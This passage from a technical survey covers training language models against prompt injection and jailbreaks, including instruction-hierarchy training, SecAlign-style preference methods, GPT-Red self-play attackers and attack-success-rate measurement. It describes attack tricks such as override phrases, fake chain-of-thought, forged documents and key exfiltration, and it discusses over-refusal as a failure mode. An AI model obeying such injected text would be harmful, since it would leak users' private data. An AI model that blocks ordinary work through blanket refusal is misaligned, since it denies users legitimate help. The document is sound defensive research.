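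Taken literally, the rule would not stop the malicious email from the Gemini example. A model can both summarise an inbox and forward it, so the two instructions do not conflict unless a higher-ranking message forbids forwarding. OpenAI's 2024 hierarchy paper avoided this problem by having the model ignore all instructions in tool outputs, and SecAlign does the same for its data field.

Each IH-Challenge task consists of a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that checks the response. The instruction might require a certain word or forbid revealing a password. Guo and colleagues left out tasks that only a model judge could grade, including jailbreaks, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also kept the tasks easy. Otherwise the attacker could win by making a task harder, for example by turning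 a small counting problem into one with thousands of words, and the model would learn nothing about whose instructions to follow.

An attacker model fills the slot during training. It writes a message, tests it on the current version of the defending model, checks how the program graded the response, and revises the message until it runs out of attempts. The defender then responds several times to the final message, and reinforcement learning makes the responses that passed more likely. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks still get harder because it always works against the latest defender. OpenAI later went further with GPT-Red by training both sides together.

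The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its score on a fixed internal set of prompt injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%. People who could revise their attacks did better than the fixed set. OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to attack the models, with a shared bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model, averaging 33 attempts per task, and in 11.7% against the trained one, averaging 52. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning against the trained GPT-5-Mini also succeeded increasingly often as its training continued.

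The hierarchy also helped with harmful requests, although no training task involved them. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Guo and colleagues suggest that a user's harmful request then becomes another low-priority instruction that conflicts with a higher-priority one.

### Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for Gemini 2.5. To build the supervised data, Shi and colleagues first wrote a large set of conversations involving different tools and kinds of private information. They then used the attack methods from their red-teaming suite to generate thousands of successful injections. To get good responses to these attacks, they added a warning to the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information, and kept only the responses that resisted the attack and still carried out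 the user's request. The model therefore learned to respond this way without the warning. The researchers also wanted the responses to stay close to the model's normal output, to limit any loss of quality.

They reran their adaptive attacks on the new model, without external defences. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the best text from each method made the model leak a passport number. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function.

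| Function under attack | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%. This appears to mean 47 percentage points, or slightly more than half of the original rate, because the mean of the six figures falls from 89.4% to 42.1%. Most of the improvement is against Beam Search, which uses strings of random tokens. Attacks in ordinary language remained a serious problem, and TAP against the calendar was hardly affected.

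The team had 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team says that if it had tested Gemini 2.5 only with these old attacks, and not with adaptive ones, it would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many ways besides adversarial training, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the training. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater capability reduced the gains against ordinary-language attacks, since a model that follows instructions better can also be easier to attack. They also used the same three methods to produce the training attacks and the test attacks, so the results are little guide to how the model would handle a method it wasn't trained on. Training did work well alongside a simple defence. With the warning back in the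 prompt, TAP's success rate against the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2% for Gemini 2.5, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the same warning.

### Learning to ignore too much

A model can resist injected instructions by no longer following any instructions, or by ignoring whatever it reads. Developers want neither behavior, but both can score well in training if the examples allow it.

SecAlign had this problem, but its first tests didn't reveal it. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested the resulting model on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, but even with no attack present, the model completed only 6.2% of its tasks, down from 59.8% before the training.

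One cause was that SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In one AgentDojo task, the system message gives several instructions, and then the user asks the assistant to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. Because the user's request comes last, a model trained with injections only at the end returned an empty reply. Ye and colleagues worry about this kind of failure, in which a model behaves correctly in training for the wrong reason.

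Meta-SecAlign places about half of the injections at the start of the data instead. With everything else unchanged, this raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5% and the attack success rate from 0% to 1.9%. The researchers could not fully explain why the trained model completed more tasks than the untrained one, and they did not see this in the other models they tried.

The other change was the source of the example responses. SecAlign took them from a dataset written by an older OpenAI model, while Meta-SecAlign has the model write its own before training starts. The model is given the clean input to write the preferred response and the injected instruction alone to write the rejected one. With the older OpenAI model's responses, the trained model completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks, even with the injections in varied positions. With responses from GPT-5, a stronger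 model, it completed 57.7%, but attacks on SEP, a set of instruction-following tests, succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the model wrote its own responses. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that training on responses in another model's style changes the model's style instead of improving its security.

Developers also add examples that contain no attack. StruQ leaves half of its data clean. IH-Challenge includes tasks that look like attacks but aren't, such as a request for a password that the system message says is not confidential, and counts a refusal as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out of training, the model's average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its score on tests for over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder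 for Controllable Language Models* (2025) likewise trains on pairs of system and user messages that agree as well as pairs that conflict.

Separate clean examples aren't strictly necessary. Every training input in Meta-SecAlign contains an injection, and the model stays useful. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the data consists of the word "omelette" and an unrelated question about the origins of yoga. To write the recipe, the model has to use the dish name and disregard the question. The finished 70-billion-parameter model also became better at handling instructions as text. When asked to rewrite imperative sentences without obeying them, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before training.

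Facts from outside sources need similar treatment, because a retrieved document may rightly correct the model. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) rewards a model both for keeping a correct answer when the new evidence is false and for correcting a wrong one when the evidence is sound. It also makes 15% of the training examples benign. If it rewarded only keeping correct answers, a model could earn the full reward by never changing its answer.

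### Stronger attacks and more precise feedback

Meta-SecAlign does well against fixed attacks but poorly against attackers who adapt to it. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) used PISmith to train a separate attacker against each of several versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. With ten attempts per test case, PISmith broke the undefended version in 97.9% of cases and the Meta-SecAlign version in 94.0%.

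Weak training attacks are one likely reason. According to Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, another is the frozen reference model in the DPO loss. It is meant to keep training from damaging the model's general abilities, but it follows the attacker's instructions when the input contains an attack, so staying close to it keeps the trained model vulnerable. The developer wants a model that responds to an attacked input exactly as the original model would if the attack were absent. No such model exists, but the developer inserted the attack during training, so they still have the clean input and can check how the original model responds to it.

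SecPO therefore changes only one thing in the loss, computing the two reference probabilities on the clean input instead of the attacked one. In the dinosaur example, suppose that pasting in the question lowered the original model's log-probability of the prime-number function by 20 and raised that of the dinosaur answer by 40. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the expression in brackets, $m$, is then 6 lower under SecPO than under DPO. The size of each update depends on $\sigma(-m)$. When $m$ reaches 3 under DPO, updates are at 0.05 of their maximum size and learning from this pair has almost stopped. At the same point, $m$ is −3 under SecPO and updates are at 0.95 of the maximum, about 20 times as large. If the injection had not changed the original model's probabilities, the updates would be the same size under both methods. In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with identical data, DPO lowered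 the log-probability of insecure responses to about −400 and SecPO to about −700.

The researchers also trained on stronger attacks. For each training example, an attacker model proposed injections, a judge scored the results, and the search kept the best of 240 candidates. Training on these attacks cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign, across three adaptive attack methods, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO. With 800 attempts per AgentDojo task, the search method from Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 8.8% of cases against the finished Qwen3.6-27B and in 78.8% against the Meta-SecAlign version.

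Peng and colleagues kept the simple pasted injections and changed the feedback instead. A hijacked model often does both jobs, writing the prime-number function and then adding that dinosaurs are extinct. DPO has no place for such a response, which is neither the preferred one nor the rejected one, and reinforcement learning usually gives it a single mediocre score. SecOPD scores each token $z_t$ separately:

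$$A_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_t \mid \text{clean input},\, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta}(z_t \mid \text{attacked input},\, z_{<t})$$

Here $z_{<t}$ is the response so far. The original model, given only the clean input, assigns a fairly high probability to the function and a very low one to the remark about dinosaurs, so training discourages only the remark. PISmith's success rate fell to 9.0% with this method, compared with 61.2% for a version trained by reinforcement learning with one score per response. SecOPD never trained on optimised attacks, so better feedback can evidently make up for a good deal of weakness in the training attacks.

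The developers of both defences ran these tests themselves. The main SecPO tests also assume that the attacker can't see the model's weights, which will not always be true now that its developers have published them.

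## What is gained by training the attacker as well?

Most of the training methods described so far train only the defender. Even the attacker in IH-Challenge, which revises its messages against the latest defender, keeps the same weights, so nothing it learns on one task carries over to the next. Once nearly all of such an attacker's attempts fail, the defender learns little from further training against it, even if a better attacker could still break the model.

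Self-play trains the attacker and the defender at the same time. When the defender learns to resist an attack, the attacker stops earning reward for it and has to find another, which the defender then trains on. The largest published example is OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026. Its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent production models.

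### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trains against a collection of defender models. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training system samples a task, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. It also shows the attacker whatever the threat model allows, such as the user's latest message.
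3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises. It submits a final version when the attack seems ready or time runs out, and the system discards the practice runs.
4. Programs and model judges check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the final attack in the chosen place, and the defender resumes its task from that point.
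6. The system scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of both.

In the third step, GPT-Red has a terminal and a tool that runs the defender. It saves a draft attack to a file, sends the file to the defender and gets back a record of what the defender did, often including its token probabilities. In one published example, it wrote a script that tried five versions of an attack five times each, then submitted a version that had worked all five times.

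This ability to revise helps even an attacker without special training. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker model a fixed number of queries to a defender, either as separate attempts or with the results of its earlier attempts visible. The attacker broke more tasks when it could see those results, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

The validity check in the fourth step keeps the attacks realistic. A real attacker may control the text of a web page but not how a search tool formats its results. Without the check, an attack that changed the format would succeed in training but be impossible in practice. Depending on the task, the check may require the attack to match the expected format of a tool's output or stay under a certain length.

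### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

An attacker that trains on a few scenarios will mostly learn about those scenarios. OpenAI gets varied scenarios by converting tasks it already uses to train its models' ordinary abilities. If the task is to answer a question by searching the web, for example, the system interrupts the model when a page arrives, lets the attacker edit the page's text, and then lets the model continue. Reinforcement-learning tasks already include a way to score the model's work, so OpenAI mainly has to add a check for whether the attack succeeded.

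The converted tasks cover web browsing, email and calendar services, functions defined by outside developers, and coding. As OpenAI adds new kinds of task to its ordinary training, it can turn those into attack environments too.

In some environments, the attacker must submit a picture and can use an image generator to make it. The defender might be working from screenshots of a web page on which the attacker controls a banner advertisement or a user's comment. If the picture replaces a document the defender needs, it has to preserve the facts required for the task. A forged financial document, for example, might keep all the original figures and add an annotation containing the attack.

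For these indirect injections, the two sides' rewards are not mirror images. The attacker earns reward if its attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns reward only if it resists the attack and also completes the user's task. If each reward is 1 or 0, the inbox example from earlier has four possible outcomes:

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
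| Summarises the inbox and ignores the malicious email | 0 | 1 |
| Forwards the private mail and writes no summary | 1 | 0 |
| Forwards the private mail and writes the summary | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses to read the inbox | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the reason for the asymmetry. If each side won whenever the other lost, the defender could earn full reward by refusing to read any email, and the attacker could succeed by making the inbox unreadable, which would teach the defender nothing about whom to obey.

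Direct injections are simpler to score because they extend the IH-Challenge tasks. In those tasks the defender only has to follow a higher-priority rule, so one side's win can often count as the other's loss.

GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, with a judge that scores how close the defender's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. An attacker could cheat by pasting forbidden content into its own message and asking for a translation, which would produce a harmful-looking reply that gave the user no new information. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks and any that don't resemble a plausible conversation. They say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks spread over several turns than on its other tasks.

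### How good the trained attacker is

In a smaller experiment on IH-Challenge tasks, Wallace and colleagues compared three sources of training attacks: a prompted model with fixed weights, a prompted model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct injections.

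The tests probably favoured the defender that had practised against a trained attacker somewhat, because it would have seen more attacks of the same general sort. The paper's direct-injection tests consist of five sets of attacks from OpenAI's automated attackers, most of them trained, and one outside benchmark, Tensor Trust. The experiment supports training the attacker, but it is weaker evidence of how the defender would do against attacks from elsewhere.

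The attacks changed during training. Early ones told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later ones included what OpenAI calls a "fake chain-of-thought", in which the attacker's text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own. Ye and colleagues discovered this type of attack independently, and it fits their theory that models infer who wrote a passage from how it sounds. According to OpenAI's announcement, such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

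OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers, using scenarios from the later of the two Gray Swan Arena competitions. The scenarios and attackers' goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

Some of that lead comes from testing drafts against the defender. GPT-5.5, which wasn't trained as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still. The paper also describes the comparison in terms of average attack success rates, so the human figure may reflect a typical submission's success. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues, whose human competitors outdid their software, counted a scenario as broken if anyone in the crowd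 had broken it. Wallace and colleagues caution that their result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

Training seems to matter most on difficult targets. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 without attacker training each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios, applying lessons from earlier scenarios to later ones. They did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red has also compromised a working product, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office.

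OpenAI reports that its newest defender, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or about one in 2,000. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded more often against GPT-5.6, at just under 4% on the competition scenarios, but this was still a large improvement on earlier models.

These numbers measure how well GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, the attacker that supplied its training data. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not report training a fresh attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, which would be a harder test. Guo and colleagues' hardened GPT-5-Mini was vulnerable to an attacker trained this way. So was GPT-5.6-Terra, a different GPT-5.6 model, in Yin and colleagues' tests of indirect injection. OpenAI produced all the GPT-Red results itself, on its own models, and outsiders cannot rerun the tests because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

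A Microsoft study gives some independent support for training attackers, though on a smaller scale and only for jailbreaks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B to attack GPT-4.1 with a single message. Given the same instructions about strategy, it succeeded on 23.3% of a set of harmful requests before training and 79.1% after. They also tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had its refusals removed by an earlier method, GRP-Obliteration, but wasn't trained to attack. It succeeded on 22.5%, so making a model willing to write attacks evidently doesn't make it much better at writing them.

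### One model or two

GPT-Red and its defenders are separate models. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both roles. Their method, Self-RedTeam, deals only with jailbreaks in chat. The model first rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. Another model judges whether the request and the answer were each harmful and whether the defender refused.

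Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker can win on these by making them look so suspicious that the defender refuses. A defender that refused everything would therefore lose about half of the time.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for training both sides. Let $r(y_A, y_D)$ be a score between −1 and 1 for the attacker's prompt $y_A$ and the defender's reply $y_D$. A negative score means a harmful reply, and a plain refusal scores 0. If $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ is the average score when the attacker uses strategy $\pi_A$ and the defender uses strategy $\pi_D$, the attacker tries to lower it and the defender tries to raise it:

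$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\; V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$$

If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, then no prompt will get a harmful reply from the defender. The defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so its score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If some prompt would still get a harmful reply, which has a negative score, the attacker could do better by sending that prompt every time, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

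The argument is valid, but its guarantee is weaker than it seems. A reply counts as "safe" only if the scoring model rates it so. The argument also assumes that the attacker can find a bad prompt whenever one exists, but an attacker in training explores only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice.

The table shows results from their experiments, given as the share of adversarial prompts that produced a harmful reply or that the defender failed to refuse. The middle column is for Qwen2.5-14B trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks, and the right-hand column is for the same model trained by self-play. Both versions also had some ordinary supervised training to preserve their conversational ability.

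| Benchmark | Before training | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play did better on three of the four benchmarks and made no difference on DAN, a collection of "do anything now" jailbreaks. Attackers that adapt remained a serious problem. X-Teaming, an automated method that plans an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded 76% of the time before training and 66% after.

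Bullwinkel and colleagues alternated between training two models, ten steps for the attacker and then ten for the defender. If both start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. Yin and colleagues solved a similar problem by starting their attacker on easier targets.

The Microsoft study's most useful result is that a stronger attacker seems to produce a safer defender, although the defender also became more cautious. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, separately against attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak succeeded 85.9% of the time against the original model, 31.7% after training with the smaller attacker and 21.2% after training with the larger one. On HarmBench the rate fell from 18.8% to 8.1% and 4.7%, respectively.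 The defender answered 95.6% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones after training with the smaller attacker, but only 88.8% after training with the larger one.

In Microsoft's comparison, Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter defender was less safe than Microsoft's own, and WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 41.1% of the time. The rate was 8.5% for AdvGame, another method with a separate attacker and defender. The three methods differ in their training algorithms as well as in the number of models, so the comparison doesn't show whether two models are better than one. Separate models have a practical advantage, mentioned by OpenAI in connection with GPT-Red, in that a company can release the defender without releasing the attacker. With Self-RedTeam, the released model would also have practised writing jailbreaks.

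### More attacks or more kinds of attack

Reinforcement learning makes an attacker more likely to repeat whatever has worked. Once it finds one trick that works, it can get more reward by using that trick everywhere than by looking for another. Researchers call this mode collapse. It matters a good deal to someone who plans to train on the attacks, though it may not matter much to someone who only wants to break a model.

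Liu and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 tactics. When an attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, presumably because the defender kept learning to resist the attacker's most common tactics. But Microsoft's attacker also trained against a changing defender and still settled on a narrow set of approaches.

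Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two existing remedies that keep the attacker's choice of words more random. The first, an entropy bonus from *PISmith*, rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over more tokens. It increased diversity slightly and was difficult to tune. The second kept the randomness stable but left the dominant strategy unchanged. Because an attacker can phrase the same trick in many ways, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly.

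In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker as well, for indirect prompt injection, after checking whether more attacks make a better training set. They ran two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal and saved every attack that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer produced 4,282 working attacks and PISmith produced 7,132. PISmith also succeeded on about twice as many pairings, 68.75% compared with 33.39%.

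The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen3-4B on each set by reinforcement learning and tested both copies on 40 pairings from AgentDojo. They used three attacks that neither copy had trained on. One was ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting, and the other two were searches that could make about 250 attempts per pairing. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger set in 19 of the 40 pairings, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

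He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in place of reinforcement learning (RL). The table gives the number of hijacks in 40 pairings under the most successful attack. The last column is for attacks from their method, PIPETTE.

| Defender and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
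| Qwen3-4B, RL | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four rows, but two of those gaps are only one or two pairings, and the order is reversed in the fourth row. The other gap is eight pairings, but if the two defenders were equally robust, two independent samples of 40 would still differ by at least that much about one time in ten. The 40 pairings were also not a random sample, because He and colleagues chose ones in which simple attacks had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B. The safest reading is that thousands of extra attacks brought no clear benefit, which is still surprising.

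To find out why, He and colleagues studied how each attack works rather than how it is worded. A language model reads every successful attack and writes a short explanation of each trick in it, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One trick is to pretend that the user's task is already finished, and another is to present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list. The system turns the explanations into vectors and learns a "dictionary" of 32 basic tricks that can be combined to reproduce most of the vectors.

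Another model then rates, from 1 to 5, how completely the tricks in the dictionary explain a new attack. The explainability score, $\mathrm{ES}$, is this rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker keeps discovering new techniques, a dictionary built from its attacks should get better at explaining attacks from other sources. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the average score on ChatInject attacks levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two updates of the dictionary and drifted down in places. Both attackers kept producing successful attacks but discovered few new techniques.

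PIPETTE adds a reward for novelty to the usual reward for success:

$$r_{\mathrm{cov}} = \Phi \cdot (1 - \mathrm{ES})$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose an attack works by pretending that the task is finished, and the dictionary already contains that trick. A rating of 5 gives an $\mathrm{ES}$ of 1 and no bonus, however original the wording. A successful attack with a rating of 2 has an $\mathrm{ES}$ of 0.25 and earns a bonus of 0.75. Multiplying by $\Phi$ keeps the attacker from collecting the bonus for novel nonsense. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to an earlier trick.

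With this reward, the score on ChatInject attacks reached about 0.6 on Qwen3-4B, and the resulting defenders were the most robust in every row of the table. PIPETTE also found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so the comparison doesn't fully separate variety from quantity. But its set was only 16% larger than PISmith's, and after reinforcement learning the defender was hijacked 8 times instead of 19. He and colleagues don't claim that variety explains the whole difference. They also haven't compared the rating model's novelty scores with human judgments.

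Their method has a second half, which changes how the defender trains. The defender learns to check, before each action, whether the latest tool output is trying to redirect it and whether its planned action serves the user's task. It also gets feedback on individual tokens, as in SecOPD. For each token $y_j$ that it writes in an attacked context $H'$, the system compares two probabilities:

$$r_{\mathrm{tok}}(y_j) = \log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_j \mid H', z^{+}, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\theta}(y_j \mid H', z^{-}, y_{<j})}$$

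Here $z^{+}$ is a note telling the model to ignore the injected text, $z^{-}$ is a note telling it to obey that text, and $y_{<j}$ is what the model has written so far. Suppose the token that opens a call to the email-sending function has a probability of 0.02 after the first note and 0.6 after the second. The score is about −3.4, and training discourages that token. The notes are used only during training, when the developer knows which text is the attack.

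The full method preserved the model's usefulness better than ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks did. With no attack present, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of AgentDojo tasks before any training, 59.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 65.0% after the full method.

He and colleagues also compared their trained Qwen3-4B with PromptGuard, a classifier that screens tool outputs and discards any that look like attacks. Across 420 pairings with the fixed ChatInject attack, PromptGuard had a hijack rate of 0.24% (one case), compared with 1.43% (six cases) for the trained model. But the agent behind PromptGuard completed only 16.2% of the users' tasks, while the trained model completed 58.1%, because discarding a tool's output also discards the information the user wanted. PromptGuard was also much less reliable against attacks that didn't resemble what it looks for. One that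 used knowledge of the agent's tools succeeded 31.2% of the time against PromptGuard and 0.5% of the time against the trained model.

The evidence on attackers that adapt again comes from the 40 selected pairings. On Qwen3.6-27B, an evolutionary search hijacked the undefended model in 28 of them, the SecOPD version in 12 and the PIPETTE version in 2. The model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues note that a larger search might succeed more often. PIPETTE also never runs its attacker again on the hardened model, so any weakness introduced by the training would go unnoticed.

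When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, it often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. To get more variety, they trained it against several defenders, each robust to different things, which pushed it to look for each one's particular weakness. As a demonstration, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders and then tried the attacks that had worked on each one against the other eight, where many of them failed.

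That result shows that the attacker adapted to its opponents. It is weaker evidence that the attacks used different techniques, because even a small change of wording can stop an attack from transferring. Wallace and colleagues also don't report how much the variety improved the defenders, which He and colleagues did measure, though on far smaller models. The two approaches could be combined, since one changes the attacker's opponents and the other changes its reward. According to *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another attacker designed to find varied techniques, the red-teaming system for Google's Gemini 4 is also rewarded for new techniques rather than new wordings.

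## What does an attack success rate tell you?

The success rates quoted so far do not all measure the same thing. OpenAI's 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol is a share of attacks, Yin and colleagues' ten-attempt figures are shares of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, and Google DeepMind's Gemini figures are shares of conversations from which a single piece of text extracted the data. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often compare rates that aren't comparable. They compare this to a medical study that sets three-year survival under the standard treatment against two-year survival under a new one. The new treatment would tend to look better even if it worked no better, and enrolling more patients wouldn't correct the error.

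### Attempts and scenarios

Suppose a tester attacks $n$ scenarios $m$ times each. Let $S_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ on scenario $i$ achieves the attacker's goal, and 0 if it doesn't. The rate per attempt is the plain average:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{ij}$$

The rate within $k$ attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first $k$ attempts worked:

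$$\mathrm{ASR}@k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(S_{i1},\dots,S_{ik})$$

A rate "per scenario" is usually the share of scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeded, where $k$ is the number of attempts the tester made. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing $k$.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports success rates per attempt and per scenario for a browser test in which an attacker made ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, using extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting) and no safeguards, 20.45% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 54.24% of scenarios. Either figure could accurately be reported as the attack success rate.

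An attack success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Anthropic counts only the injections that the model viewed, because models take different routes through a website and some never open the page containing the attack. If those cases counted as failed attacks, a model that navigated poorly would look secure.

A model can also escape an attack by being bad at its job. Shi and colleagues warn that a model which can't follow instructions faithfully may be mistaken for a secure one. To allow for this, a tester can first run every task with no attack, and then count only the tasks that the model completed. If $U_i$ is 1 for those tasks and 0 for the rest, and $S_i$ is 1 if the attack on task $i$ succeeds, the conditional rate is

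$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{cond}} = \frac{\sum_i U_i S_i}{\sum_i U_i}$$

Two hypothetical agents each attempt 100 tasks. The first completes 80 when nobody attacks it, and attackers hijack it in 16 of those. The second completes only 20, and attackers hijack it in 8 of those. If no other attacks succeed, the plain rates over all 100 tasks are 16% and 8%, so the second agent looks twice as safe. The conditional rates, which count only the tasks each agent completes when nobody attacks it, are 20% and 40%, so the second agent is twice as easy to hijack on the tasks it can do.

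### Two hundred attempts against Opus 4.6

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where the model operates a computer through its windows and buttons. The attacker was Shade, an adaptive red-teaming tool from the security firm Gray Swan. For each goal, it had either one attempt or 200, over which it could refine its attack. The table gives Anthropic's results with extended thinking.

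| Model | Safeguards | 1 attempt | Within 200 attempts | Goals achieved, if there were 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | No | 17.8% | 78.6% | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 | Yes | 9.7% | 57.1% | 8 |
| Opus 4.5 | No | 28.0% | 78.6% | 11 |
| Opus 4.5 | Yes | 17.3% | 64.3% | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | No | 41.8% | 92.9% | 13 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 25.2% | 85.7% | 12 |

The last column is an inference. Anthropic doesn't give the number of goals, but every 200-attempt figure is a multiple of one fourteenth, so there were probably 14.

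If every attempt on Opus 4.6 without safeguards had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{200} \approx 1 - 10^{-17}$$

which is 100% for any practical purpose. All 14 goals should have fallen, yet about three survived. Some goals must therefore be far harder to achieve than others. If goal $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ per attempt, the expected rate is

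$$\mathrm{ASR}@k = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

and this can never exceed the figure for equal chances with the same average. Two invented models make the difference plain. Both have a 10% success rate per attempt, but in one every scenario has a 10% chance of breaking, while in the other a tenth of the scenarios always break and the rest never do. After ten attempts the attacker has broken about 65% of scenarios on the first model and still only 10% on the second.

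Anthropic's browser test, which has many more scenarios, shows the same pattern. Against Sonnet 4.5, 20.45% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were equally likely to succeed in every scenario, ten attempts at each would have broken about 90% of scenarios, but they broke 54%.

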